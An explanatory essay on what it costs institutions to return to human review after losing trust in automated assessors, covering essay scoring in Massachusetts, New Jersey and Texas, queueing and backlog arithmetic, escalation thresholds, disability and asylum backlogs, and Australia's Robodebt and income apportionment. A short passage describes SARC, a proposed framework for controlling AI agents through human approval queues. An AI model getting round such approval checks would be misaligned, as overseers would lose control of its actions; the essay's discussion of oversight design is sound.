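# The cost of returning to human review when automated assessors lose trust

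## What an automated assessor is and how it loses trust

An automated assessor is a computer system that scores, classifies or decides cases that people would otherwise judge. Schools use such systems to mark essays, welfare agencies to look for overpayments, online platforms to filter posts, and AI developers to check the output of other AI systems. When an institution stops trusting its assessor, the usual plan is a human fallback, in which people take back some or all of the work. The cost of the fallback depends largely on how much of the work the system had been doing and on what went wrong.

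Automated assessment follows much the same steps everywhere. The system computes a score for a case, such as an essay or a benefit claim, and a rule turns that score into a decision, such as a mark, a payment or a refusal. Human reviewers can be involved in three ways. They can decide every case, with or without a machine score beside them, decide only the cases that the system escalates to them, or let the machine's decisions stand and check a sample afterwards.

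Massachusetts uses people in all three roles on a single set of exams. According to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a guide from the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, every grade 10 English essay gets one score from the computer and one from a person. In grades 3 to 8, the computer gives the first score, and people check its scoring on 10 percent of the essays. Any essay the computer cannot score goes to a person.

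New Jersey has moved much further towards machine scoring. Around 2016, one person and one computer scored each piece of writing, and the state brought in a second person when the two scores were far apart. Jeffrey Hauger, who ran the state's assessments until 2018, recalled in Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* that "the human was always involved throughout the process back then". By 2025, an automated system alone scored about 90 percent of the essays on the state's tests and high-school exit exams.

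Under the rules in New Meridian's (2025) technical report on New Jersey's spring 2024 tests, any human score overrides the machine's. The machine's score becomes final only if no person has scored the essay. A year later, this was the case for nine in ten essays.

### Errors, thresholds and drift

Suppose a computer marks 1,000 essays. A mark is an error if a careful panel using the scoring guide would change it. The computer also gives each mark a risk score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for marks that are more likely to be wrong. If the risk score is above a set level, called the escalation threshold, the essay goes to a human reviewer instead of keeping the computer's mark.

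In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 essays, 100 lie above a threshold of 70. Reviewers find that 40 of those essays were marked wrongly. The other 60 are false alarms, meaning correct marks that were flagged as errors. Among the 900 essays below the threshold, 20 wrong marks go out.

| | Essays sent to reviewers | Errors found | False alarms | Errors that go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 70 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
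| Threshold at 50 | 250 | 52 | 198 | 8 |
| Threshold at 70, after drift | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold to 50 catches more, at a price. Reviewers read 150 extra essays to find 12 extra errors, roughly one in every twelve or thirteen, where the first 100 essays yielded two in every five. (The table also assumes that reviewers spot every error they read, which is generous.)

The bottom row shows reliability drift, in which the same machine score goes with more errors than before. The system still sends reviewers 100 essays and they still find 40 errors, so the week looks normal to them. But wrong marks have tripled among the 900 essays below the threshold. Only a check of those essays can reveal the increase, and a small check may miss it. A random tenth of them would contain two errors on average before the drift and six after it, but about one time in twenty, a sample taken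 after the drift would still contain two or fewer.

Texas uses a threshold like this for its state reading and language arts exams. In *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency reported that its scoring engine did badly on the essays routed to people as low-confidence. The agency took this as a good sign, since it meant the threshold was picking out essays that were hard to score. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many errors the engine made on essays not flagged as low-confidence. For those, the agency relied on a random sample, on which every question met its criteria.

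Drift often starts with the people who submit the cases. *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) describes a study at ETS, the testing company where Hao is a research director, that used the writing section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The ETS scoring engine, e-rater, gave AI-generated essays higher marks than trained human raters did. ETS had built e-rater on essays by people, whose clean grammar and tidy organisation tend to go with sound reasoning, so the engine could use easily computed features as a stand-in for the quality of the argument. Generative AI breaks that link because it produces polished prose whether or not the reasoning is sound.

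Hao insists that the result does not make e-rater flawed. That is fair to its developers, but it does little to reassure people who rely on the marks. The study compared sets of essays and did not measure how much marks have changed in live use. Hao also says the problem mainly affects unsupervised writing, so a supervised exam without chatbot access is far less exposed than homework.

### How trust goes

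*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what withdrawn AI systems leave behind, lists reasons institutions abandon these systems, including poor performance, legal challenges, political backlash and vendors pulling out. When planning a fallback, it helps to ask how much each reason reveals about which decisions were wrong.

A measured decline, of the kind the ETS study hints at, can tell an institution that perhaps 7 marks in 100 are bad, but not which ones. A discovered fault is easier to deal with, because engineers can often trace which cases passed through the broken part. A court ruling can cover everything decided under an unlawful rule, including decisions that happened to be right, as Australia found with Robodebt, its computerised scheme for raising debts against welfare recipients. Public rejection may not show which individual cases are wrong. When Steve Beatty, president of New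 Jersey's largest teachers' union, told reporters that the union wanted trained educators to do the scoring, he was objecting to the practice rather than to a particular batch of essays. If a vendor withdraws its product or the system goes down, the old decisions may be perfectly good, but the institution has nobody to decide new cases.

An automated assessor can also lose trust when the evidence supports its accuracy. In July 2025 a Texas court ruled against school districts that had questioned the state's automated scoring. District leaders had pointed to the large number of zeros on essays and to how often human rescoring raised marks. According to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, the court held that the state's experts had "supported the validity and reliability of automated scoring in great detail". Chief Justice Scott Brister added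 that written answers do not lend themselves to precise scores, so a higher mark on a second reading is weaker evidence of a scoring error than it seems. The court relied on expert testimony rather than a new measurement, but the evidence before it supported the automated scoring. Districts were not reassured, and requests for rescoring nearly tripled the next spring, according to Texas Tribune figures in Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), although people had given the original mark in 42 percent of the cases where the score went up.

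Conversely, a system can be wrong for weeks while everyone still trusts it, as happened in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025.

### The Massachusetts rescoring of 2025

Massachusetts adopted machine scoring because it might get results to students, parents and schools sooner (Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education, *Update on Automated Test Scoring*, 2019). By 2025, a computer was giving the first score on essays in most grades.

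Each summer the state sends preliminary results to school districts and gives them time to report anything odd. In mid-July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the essays, and told the principal and the district. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. Two scores were off by one and two points, and the third essay, which had received a zero out of seven, she scored as a six. The state alerted its testing contractor, Cognia, which investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state also rechecked the distribution of scores in randomly chosen batches. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) put the total at roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The state said it had resolved the problem by early August.

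These figures come from the department and appear inconsistent. It said the errors affected one or two students per district on average, but 1,400 essays across 145 affected districts is nearly ten per district. The department also attributed the errors to a "technical issue" without telling Boston.com what the issue was, or whether people or the repaired engine assigned the new marks.

People were already rereading a tenth of the essays, but they may have missed the problem because so few essays were misscored. If the state drew its 10 percent at random from the whole pool, about 140 of the misscored essays would have been among some 75,000 rereadings, or two in every thousand. Markers ordinarily disagree far more often than that. To qualify as a scorer in New Jersey, for example, a person has to match the approved marks exactly only about 70 percent of the time. Two extra mismatches per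 thousand would go unnoticed unless somebody was looking specifically for very large gaps. The Lowell teacher knew the student and could hardly miss the zero, but might well have let the one-point error pass without comment.

This fallback took little work. The 1,400 faulty essays were fewer than one in 500 of the total, and Cognia could identify them, so nobody had to reread the other 748,600. If the job did need people, the state already had human scorers who mark every short written answer on its exams and give grade 10 essays a score. They train on each question and pass a qualifying test before they start. At an assumed twenty essays an hour, 1,400 essays would take 70 hours, compared with 37,500 hours for all 750,000. The correction was also finished before the fall, the earliest that families normally receive full reports.

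Crocker-Roberge suggested that a split of 90 percent machine to 10 percent human might not yet be enough for results this important.

### Ways back and their hidden costs

Changing that split would be a partial reversion, in which people take over some of the machine's cases, or check more of them, while it still handles the rest. In a full reversion, people decide every case. In a pause, nobody decides cases until the old system is repaired or replaced. This creates a backlog, which is easy to overlook when an institution announces the pause because it builds up later.

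Even a partial return to human scoring would greatly increase the number of essays people read in New Jersey, where machines scored 90 percent of student writing in 2025. Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a consulting firm, told reporters he was comfortable with machines scoring about 80 percent, which would double the human share. Cambium, the company running the state's new tests, assumed in its proposal that people would score 25 percent of responses, two and a half times the 2025 share. Returning entirely to human scoring would require people to read ten times as many essays as in 2025.

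A budget for human review usually includes reading hours but tends to omit other burdens, the most visible of which is delay. New Jersey's spring 2026 results came out later than usual. Schiff and Boczany (2026), in *2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Standard Setting*, a presentation from the state's education department, attributed this to "extensive hand scoring" of the writing and the need to set new performance standards for a new test. The New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* mentions only the new standards, so it is unclear how much of the delay hand scoring caused. The state also gave no sign that it had lost trust in its scoring engine. Testing was due to finish at the end of May, and Newark families could expect scores around 7 October. Chalkbeat's *Newark’s delayed state test scores should reach families in October* (2026)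 reported that educators there began the school year without the results they typically use to plan teacher training.

An office that switches off a distrusted system without saving its inputs, scores and thresholds also loses the evidence it needs to work out which decisions were wrong. Frimpong warns that staff go on treating the outputs a withdrawn system leaves on file as plain facts about people, and proposes that institutions freeze the record of past decisions when they shut a system down. Documented cases are scarce. One of Frimpong's two main examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned, and Frimpong concedes that no independently verified account shows how the tool affected hiring there afterwards.

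Reviewers who take over the machine's cases leave other work undone. In Massachusetts, the human scorers also mark civics, mathematics and science answers, and the state uses their essay scores to train and test the engine. If they are away from that work for long enough, repairing the engine takes longer too.

Human scorers also make mistakes, and catching those takes more reading. On New Jersey's 2024 tests, the contractor Pearson sent at least 10 percent of responses for a second score, had supervisors reread about 5 percent of the hand-scored ones, and included one pre-scored response for every 25 live ones. That adds at least 19 or so readings per hundred essays. A computer could supply some of the second scores, but that doesn't help when the computer's scoring is in doubt. English scorers had to give the pre-scored responses exactly the assigned score at least 65 percent of the time.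 If a scorer fell short and further training did not help, Pearson took that person off the question, deleted every score they had given, and had someone else rescore those essays.

The last omission is the cost of keeping human markers ready to take over. Cambium's proposal for New Jersey named a separate company, Measurement Incorporated, to supply and train the people who score the flagged essays, and those people have work every year. Being able to score the other 75 percent of essays by hand at short notice would mean paying for trained markers who have nothing to mark while the automated scoring works properly.

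## How a backlog forms when people take over a machine's cases

Few institutions pay for that kind of reserve. They employ enough reviewers for the cases the machine leaves them, plus a small margin. If the machine stops, its cases keep arriving, and those that nobody has time to decide form a backlog. It grows each week by the number of arrivals minus review capacity, which is the number of cases the available reviewers can finish. Once capacity exceeds arrivals again, the time needed to clear the backlog is its size divided by the spare capacity:

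weeks to clear = backlog ÷ (review capacity − arrivals)

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 cases a week. Its automated assessor decides 9,000 of them, and its reviewers, who can handle up to 1,100, decide the other 1,000. Then the agency loses trust in the assessor and sends every case to the reviewers. They decide 1,100 a week, so the backlog grows by 8,900 a week. After eight weeks, 71,200 cases are waiting.

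At that point engineers finish the repair and the machine takes back its 9,000 cases a week. The reviewers again receive 1,000 new cases a week, which leaves them time for 100 old ones, so they need 712 weeks, or nearly fourteen years, to clear the backlog. A single week of full reversion would have created a backlog that took 89 weeks to clear. In a partial reversion, the reviewers can take over only about 1 percent of the machine's cases before a backlog starts to form.

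Adding staff clears a backlog much faster, because once reviewers can keep up with new cases, all the additional time goes to old ones. If the original staff can review 10% more cases than arrive, doubling the staff multiplies the capacity left for the backlog by twelve.

| Review capacity per week | Spare capacity per week | Weeks to clear 71,200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 (existing staff) | 100 | 712 |
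| 1,210 (a tenth more) | 210 | 339 |
| 1,650 (half as many again) | 650 | 110 |
| 2,200 (double) | 1,200 | 59 |

The agency could also let the repaired machine decide its usual nine in ten of the waiting cases. That would leave 7,120 for the existing staff, about 71 weeks' work. But this only works if the people waiting will accept a decision from the machine and the law allows it. An agency that has promised everyone in the queue a human decision can't use this option, even though it is the quickest way to clear the backlog.

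These sums hold up fairly well against real figures. In the United States, state offices decide whether applicants are medically eligible for disability benefits from the Social Security Administration (SSA). People make these decisions, and the offices had not withdrawn a machine, so their figures show how a human queue behaves by itself. Data in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination Services* (2025) show that the offices received 748,000 more initial claims than they decided from fiscal year 2020 to 2024. The number pending rose by 603,000, to nearly 1.18 million. Subtracting decisions from arrivals overestimates this rise by about a quarter, presumably because some claims leave the queue without a decision. Still, a shortfall of 7 percent of arrivals was enough to double the backlog in five years, and average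 processing time rose from 121 days to 238.

### Why waits climb before reviewers are fully busy

Queues form even when capacity exceeds arrivals, because cases arrive in clumps and some take far longer than others. A reviewer who has nothing to do on a quiet morning cannot save that time for a busy afternoon. The subtraction leaves out these queues because it treats cases as a steady flow, in which a team with any slack has no queue.

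Bestavros (2003), in *Elementary Queuing Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, derives the simplest version, in which one reviewer takes cases in order. Cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the reviewer can finish them at an average rate μ, with review times that also vary at random. The ratio ρ = λ/μ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. In the long run, the number of cases present must rise from any given level as often as it falls back to it. Having n + 1 cases present is therefore ρ times as likely as having n, and the average number present is ρ/(1 − ρ).

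A result known as Little's law turns this number into a time. It equates the average number of cases present with the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case spends there. Dividing by λ and subtracting the review itself gives the average wait before a review begins:

average wait = ρ ÷ (μ × (1 − ρ))

If a review takes an hour on average, a case waits an average of one hour when the reviewer is busy 50 percent of the time. The wait is four hours at 80 percent, nine at 90 percent, nineteen at 95 percent and ninety-nine at 99 percent. At 100 percent, the queue grows without limit.

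The reviewers in the example are busy about 91 percent of the time before the machine fails. If we treat the whole team as one very fast reviewer, the formula gives an average wait of about 22 minutes in a forty-hour week. A manager would see a healthy queue, with no sign that the backlog from eight bad weeks would take fourteen years to clear.

The margin can disappear even if the machine still handles all its cases. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical study of work in which people check AI drafts, shows that longer checks push the system closer to capacity and delay every other task. In the example, 1,000 cases arrive each week and reviewers can finish 1,100. A modest loss of confidence in the machine's drafts could easily make them spend a tenth longer on each case, which would cut the number they finish to 1,000.

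Some decisions have a deadline. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), applies the many-reviewer version of this queue to actions that need human approval. If the average wait is longer than the time left to reverse the action, escalation does no good, even if the queue is stable. The framework therefore makes the escalation rule depend on staffing, and denies an action if no reviewer can reach it in time. Denial by default is a sensible precaution when an agent tries to delete files, but if it were applied to benefit claims, people would be refused because the agency had too few reviewers.

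### Deciding which cases people should take

An agency can adjust its threshold for escalating cases to people instead of sending them every case. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) work out how that threshold should change as the queue grows and the machine becomes less reliable. They argue that much earlier research on when a machine should defer to people assigned a fixed penalty to each human review. When the team's size is fixed, however, each review also delays the cases behind it.

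In their model, cases arrive at random and each immediately gets a risk score between 0 and 1. A controller either accepts the machine's decision or sends the case to a reviewer. Machine errors have a cost, each review carries a fee, and delay costs more the longer the queue is. The machine also moves at random between states of reliability, and drift is a move to a worse state, where its errors cost more on average. The controller should escalate a case when

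C(s, θ) ≥ f + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)]

On the left, C is the expected cost of leaving a case with risk score s to the machine when the machine's reliability state is θ. On the right, f is the review fee. V is the total expected future cost, with later costs discounted, if q cases are already with the reviewers and the controller makes the best choices from then on. The part in brackets is therefore the cost of adding one case to the queue, which Wang and Rachev call the shadow price of capacity.

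In their simulation, the review fee is 2, and leaving a case to the machine costs 50s² on average in normal conditions. If lengthening the queue cost nothing, the threshold would be 0.2, since 50 × 0.2² = 2. If an extra case in the queue cost 6, the threshold would rise to 0.4, and if it cost 16, to 0.6. The threshold rises with the backlog because an extra case costs more when the queue is long. It then holds up many others, whereas in a short queue it may only fill time that a reviewer would have spent idle.

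Drift normally lowers the threshold. In the simulation, it doubles the cost of machine error to 100s², so with the queue price still at 6, the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.28 and more cases go to people. But drift also makes reviewers' time scarcer, which can raise the queue price. If the queue price rose from 6 to 14, the threshold would stay at 0.4. If the queue price rose above 14, the controller should escalate fewer cases during drift than before.

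Wang and Rachev's proof that the threshold falls therefore requires that, at every risk score, drift raise the loss from machine error by at least as much as it raises the loss from adding a case to the queue. In their simulation, machine error on a case with a score of zero causes no loss with or without drift, so the condition would hold only if drift did not raise the queue loss at all. The threshold they plot still falls during drift, which suggests that the result holds more widely than they proved. The model's controller also detects drift immediately, whereas Massachusetts found its scoring fault only after a teacher noticed some odd marks.

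Raising the threshold always shortens the queue, but it leaves riskier cases with the machine. If the institution limits the expected loss from the machine's errors, that limit sets the highest safe threshold for each reliability state, and therefore the smallest number of cases that people must review. Wang and Rachev average this number across the states, weighted by the time the machine spends in each. If the average is below review capacity, at least one policy keeps the queue stable within the safety limit. If it is above capacity, either the queue grows without end or the institution breaks its own limit.

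For instance, suppose 10 cases arrive each minute and a team can finish 6. For safety, people must review half the cases in normal conditions and nine in ten during drift. If drift takes up a fifth of the time, they must review an average of 5.8 cases a minute, which is just within their capacity. If it takes up three-tenths of the time, the average rises to 6.2, and no choice of threshold will prevent a backlog. The institution then needs more reviewers or fewer cases. The agency that received 10,000 cases a week and could review only 1,100 was far past this point from the first day of its full reversion.

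Wang and Rachev also simulated 10,000 minutes of content moderation, with 10 posts arriving per minute and five reviewers. Drift began after 20 minutes on average and lasted about 5 minutes. They compared a static policy with one fixed threshold, a drift-blind policy that responded to the queue but not to the machine's reliability, and the optimal policy, which responded to both.

| Policy | Average total cost | Severe error rate | Average queue length |
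|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 58.37 | 40.85% | 0.22 |
| Drift-blind | 27.00 | 4.65% | 5.78 |
| Optimal | 26.05 | 2.54% | 6.14 |

The optimal policy cost 55 percent less than the static one, almost entirely because it responded to the queue. Responding to drift as well reduced the cost by only another 3.5 percent, but it cut severe errors by nearly half.

The static policy makes a poor comparison, though. Wang and Rachev say it built up massive queues, but their table gives it an average queue of 0.22, and their model counts cases under review as part of the queue. At 50 seconds per review, that means reviewers received about one case every four minutes and were idle nearly all the time, so the threshold was evidently far too high. Under the standard queue formulas, with the simulation's own arrival rates and costs, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would cost about 23 a minute. That is lower than the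 reported cost of the optimal policy, which no fixed threshold should be able to beat, so something in the simulation or its reported figures is probably wrong.

The paper also makes a simpler error in the team's capacity. Five reviewers who each finish 1.2 cases a minute finish 6 in total, not the 7.5 the paper gives. A manager who planned for 7.5 would expect the team to keep up with 6.2 new cases a minute, but the queue would keep growing.

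The escalation rule and the capacity boundary do not depend on these simulated numbers, but they do assume that reviewers are always right and never slow down, as Wang and Rachev acknowledge. In the model, sending a case to a person removes the error. If reviewers are tired or out of practice, escalation improves safety less, and the same number of people may be unable to meet the same safety limit.

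### Can an institution simply hire more reviewers?

Everything so far treats the number of reviewers as fixed, but an institution with enough money can hire more. In the earlier table, doubling the staff cut fourteen years to little more than one, which makes hiring look very attractive, but the table leaves out the time it takes to find and train new reviewers.

Hiring worked at Services Australia, which handles the country's welfare and Medicare claims. In 2023 it set out to recruit 3,000 extra staff, and by February 2024 it had them. Brown's *More than 1m claims outstanding at Services Australia* reported that the backlog was still 1.1 million claims in December. The chief executive, David Hazlehurst, told senators that some of the most experienced staff were training the newcomers, and so "they're not answering calls or processing claims". The backlog peaked at 1.35 million in February.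 By 3 June it had fallen to 607,000, according to Services Australia's *CEO Opening Statement* (2024), which attributed much of the fall to more than 5,000 new staff who had finished training by then.

Once the recruits were ready, hiring cut a very large backlog by more than half in about four months. This was still slower than Hazlehurst's goal of 400,000 to 500,000 claims by April. Some of the work was also fairly simple, such as Medicare online accounts and applications for low-income cards. A new employee can probably learn to process a card application much sooner than to judge whether someone is too ill to work.

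American disability examiners handle difficult cases, sometimes with thousands of pages of medical evidence for one claimant. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that new examiners typically train for a year and take about two years to increase the number of cases their office completes. New Jersey's hiring process alone takes nine months. An average of 19 percent of examiners left each year from 2019 to 2023. At that rate, an office with 1,000 examiners would have to recruit 190 a year to stay the same size.

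Training new examiners left SSA with fewer people to decide cases. *Social Security Disability Claims Pending Determination* (Goss and Stephens, 2024), by SSA's own actuaries, compares 2018 with 2023. The number of examiners hardly changed, from 7,021 to 7,039, but the number of trainees rose from 296 to 1,340, and the number of trained examiners who were not busy teaching fell by 21 percent. Decisions of all kinds fell by 20 percent. The trained examiners who were not teaching each completed slightly more cases than in 2018, so output fell because there were too few of them.

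The actuaries' figures suggest that the drop came mostly from trained examiners leaving, although the Social Security Advisory Board (2025) blames all of it on experienced staff being pulled away to teach. The actuaries assume one teacher for every three trainees, so teaching accounts for about 350 of the 1,375 trained examiners missing from casework. The other 1,000 or so had left and been replaced by trainees. The board's criticism of hiring in bursts is better supported. SSA's freezes and late approvals lead to these bursts, which force offices to train very large classes at once.

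The agency with 71,200 waiting cases would face the same trouble if it tried to double its staff. Suppose it needs nine months to recruit and a year to train, during which the recruits decide no cases and each group of three needs one experienced reviewer to teach it. In the first nine months, the existing staff reduce the backlog by 3,900. Then a third of them stop deciding cases in order to teach, and capacity drops to 733 cases a week while 1,000 new ones arrive. By the end of the training year, the backlog has reached about 81,000, larger than when the machine came back. Capacity then doubles, and clearing the backlog takes another 68 weeks.

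The recovery takes about three years, compared with 59 weeks in the table. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that nobody leaves and that recruits work at full speed as soon as their training ends. A smaller intake would avoid the dip. With its spare capacity of 100 cases a week, the agency could train about 27 recruits for every 100 existing reviewers and still keep up with new cases, but it could not start reducing the backlog until the training was over.

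Institutions can sometimes add capacity sooner by changing how the work is done. In May 2024 Goss and Stephens projected that even with 20 percent more examiners, phased in from 2025 to 2029, the backlog of initial claims would start to shrink only by 2028. It peaked the next month. The Social Security Administration (2025) reported that the backlog fell from more than 1.26 million claims in June 2024 to 865,000 by November 2025. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives a later figure of 911,000, which is somewhat higher but still well below the peak.

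SSA credits its digital services for the improvement, but other changes probably helped too. Many of the trainees hired earlier had qualified, and the number of experienced examiners rose from 5,594 in 2023 to 6,072 in 2024. In June 2024 SSA also cut the work history that examiners must consider from fifteen years to five, which immediately reduced the work on each claim. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed.

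Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tried to train new caseworkers while working through a backlog. According to the National Audit Office's *The asylum and protection transformation programme* (2023), training an asylum caseworker can take six months. By April 2023 the department had about 1,270 caseworkers, but only around half were deciding claims, and about 140 of those were fully trained and working independently. Weekly decisions still rose from about 690 in July 2022 to 1,310, partly because the department had simplified the process for nationalities whose claims it was most likely to grant. It concentrated on claims made before 28 June 2022 and cut them from over 100,000 to about 77,000. Meanwhile, the number of newer claims waiting for a decision grew to almost 61,000 by April.

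Quality also suffered as the department sped up its work. Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the department had missed its quality targets for both interviews and decisions for more than two years. The target for decisions was that at least 75 percent should earn one of the top two quality scores. Tuckett attributed the failure partly to rushed recruitment with lower entry standards, compressed training and managers' focus on output. The backlog of appeals had also grown, though the inspection did not establish how much of the growth came from poor decisions and how much from the larger number of decisions. When a tribunal overturns a refusal, two sets of decision-makers have spent time on the case and the applicant has waited in both queues.

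## Reopening past decisions in welfare

Appeals arrive one at a time, from people who think a decision was wrong. When an institution abandons a method of deciding, every decision made that way becomes doubtful at once, including those nobody complained about. Some may be decades old, and staff have to find the wrong ones before they can correct them.

Reopening past decisions is sometimes easy, as it was with the misscored essays in Massachusetts. It is often harder for a welfare agency, because a file may show how much a person owed but not how anyone calculated it. Australia has faced this problem twice, with Robodebt, an automated scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, and with income apportionment, a rule welfare staff used for about thirty years to allocate wages to benefit periods.

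### Robodebt and its refunds

The Australian government set up Robodebt to find welfare recipients who had underreported their earnings as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Welfare payments shrink as earnings rise, and the law at the time tested earnings fortnight by fortnight. Robodebt compared recipients' reports with tax records, which usually gave a total for a longer period, up to a year. It divided that total evenly across the fortnights, a step called income averaging.

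Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, loses her job, and claims benefits for the next six months, correctly reporting no earnings. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight she was on benefits. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but people who claim unemployment benefits seldom do.

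The department wrote to people whose figures did not match and asked them to explain. If they didn't reply, it could raise a debt against them based only on the average. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

In November 2019 the department told staff to stop raising debts on averaging alone. According to The New Daily's *‘Remarkable turnaround’: Government can’t reveal extent of robo-debt scheme*, staff would look for more evidence even if the person did not respond. The department would also freeze recovery of existing debts and review them. This was a partial return to human review, since the minister, Stuart Robert, said averaging would still help decide whom to question. People would then have to establish whether there was a debt.

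The size of the review was unclear. Robert spoke of a "small cohort", but in February 2019 the department could not say how many of its debts relied on averaging. Melissa Donnelly, national secretary of the public sector union, welcomed the return of human oversight. But she warned in SBS's *Centrelink halts 'extraordinary mess' robo-debt scheme targeting welfare recipients* that it would "mean nothing if there aren't enough permanent, properly trained staff", and said there was already a huge backlog.

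In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly by averaging, rather than correcting each one. This was much easier for staff, who only had to know that averaging had been used. Correcting a debt would have required them to know what the person earned in each fortnight, perhaps nine years earlier. The drawback was that people who really had been overpaid no longer had to pay anything back.

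The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists the costs known by the end of the royal commission: A$971 million across government agencies, A$1.2 billion for the settlement, A$112 million in compensation and A$30 million for the commission itself. The settlement figure already includes the compensation, along with refunds and cancelled debts, so adding all four figures would count the compensation twice. The agencies' costs alone came to nearly two-thirds of the A$1.5 billion that the wider savings package was supposed to bring in over five years.

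About 125,000 people will share another A$475 million under a later class action settlement. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that they should receive it before the end of 2026, seven years after the department stopped relying on averaging alone.

Some people in the Robodebt programs answered the department's letters with payslips or bank statements, which staff used to calculate their debts. The government did not cancel those debts. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action were ineligible for this reason, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025). The library thinks it likely that many of these debts, though calculated from people's own records rather than averaged income, relied on income apportionment, which was also unlawful.

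### Income apportionment

Income apportionment was a calculation rule, not an AI system, but it provides the best measurements of the work needed to redo official decisions by hand. The government sampled old debts, timed the staff who recalculated them and checked their work.

The law required staff to count wages in the benefit fortnight in which the person first earned, derived or received them. Many payslips showed only a total for a pay period that straddled two benefit fortnights, so under the rule staff divided the total by the number of days in the pay period and gave each benefit fortnight its share. The law generally did not allow this, and the method could count some of the money in a fortnight in which the person had not worked.

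Moving wages between fortnights can change the benefit even when total wages stay the same. Suppose a benefit of A$600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. If someone earns A$300 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, the benefit falls by A$75. Apportionment spreads the A$300 evenly over both fortnights, which gives no reduction and makes the debt too small. If someone earns A$1,600 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, they lose the first A$600 payment but keep all of the second. Apportionment reduces each payment by A$325, or A$650 in total, which makes the debt A$50 too large.

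Klapdor reports in *Miscalculation* that officials have traced the practice back to at least 1991 but could not establish when or why it began. A change to income reporting, made for unrelated reasons, ended it in December 2020. By then a Senate committee had begun asking about it, and in early 2021 a tribunal rejected the practice in several cases while accepting it in others. Services Australia stopped raising the older debts in mid-2021. In August 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman disclosed that the practice had been unlawful, and that October the agency paused recovery of the debts people were still paying.

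According to the Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment*, the government's analysis of its options, about 5.5 million debts might be affected. They belonged to some 3 million people and were worth A$4.4 billion, with a median of A$330. The debts were 19 years old on average, and people had fully repaid 97 percent of them. The pauses covered 148,000 debts still under recovery, 16,000 formal reviews and 6,000 requests for an explanation, which the department put at about 160,000 activities after allowing for overlap. Work on another 87,000 possible overpayments had also stopped.

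A pause spares people from repaying, but it leaves the debt on their record. Some told Services Australia that the unresolved debt had got in the way of a loan, a job or the settling of a dead relative's estate.

### Finding the affected debts

The number of debts is only "potentially" 5.5 million because the computer records do not show which method staff used. In its second sampling exercise, which began in November 2023, Services Australia found that somebody had to open each record to work out the method. The agency asked its archives for the paper files of 893 people with older debts. The files took twelve weeks to arrive, and in 20 cases the archives had no file.

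The department's staff analysed 970 debts that involved wages and found that income apportionment had affected 614 of them, or 63 percent. They could not recalculate a third of these because the records lacked enough evidence. They recalculated the other 409, mostly by counting wages in the fortnight the employer paid them.

| Result of recalculation | Debts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Debt fell, but the person still owed something | 243 | 59% |
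| Debt fell to zero or below | 29 | 7% |
| Debt rose | 126 | 31% |
| No change | 11 | 3% |

Sixty-six percent of the recalculated debts fell. The median change was less than A$100, and in more than 90 percent of cases the person still owed money. For most people, the unlawful method had produced a debt close to the lawful amount.

This is reasonable evidence about debts from 2003 onwards. It is weaker for older debts, which the sample left out, and there must be many of them because the average age is 19 years. Nobody contacted employers or banks, so the results cover only people whose old payslips were still on file. The median also doesn't show how much the worst-affected people lost. If 7 percent of all the affected debts would fall to zero when recalculated, the government raised roughly 250,000 debts that should never have existed.

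### Whether the second answer is better than the first

Redoing a decision by hand helps only if the new answer is more reliable. In the second exercise, quality checkers reviewed 722 initial assessments of whether apportionment had affected a debt and judged 70 percent of them accurate. They also reviewed 506 recalculations and judged 62 percent accurate. The staff worked in the agency's payment-checking and appeals teams and had just had three days of refresher training.

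The initial assessments may look worse than they were, because checkers reviewed every case from beginners but only some from staff who had proved themselves. Checkers reviewed recalculations regardless of who had done them, so this bias doesn't explain why nearly four in ten needed correcting. The agency blamed the complexity of calculating over long periods, and its tool could not handle some older rules.

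Some of the mistakes were large. Emails among senior officials at Services Australia (2023) track the first sampling exercise day by day. On 29 August that year, seven recalculated debts had risen by an average of A$7,159, one of them by A$25,779. Two days later, checkers had found errors in three recalculations, including that one, and the average increase was down to A$621. On 4 September another debt appeared to have fallen by A$30,074, but the checkers corrected that recalculation the next day.

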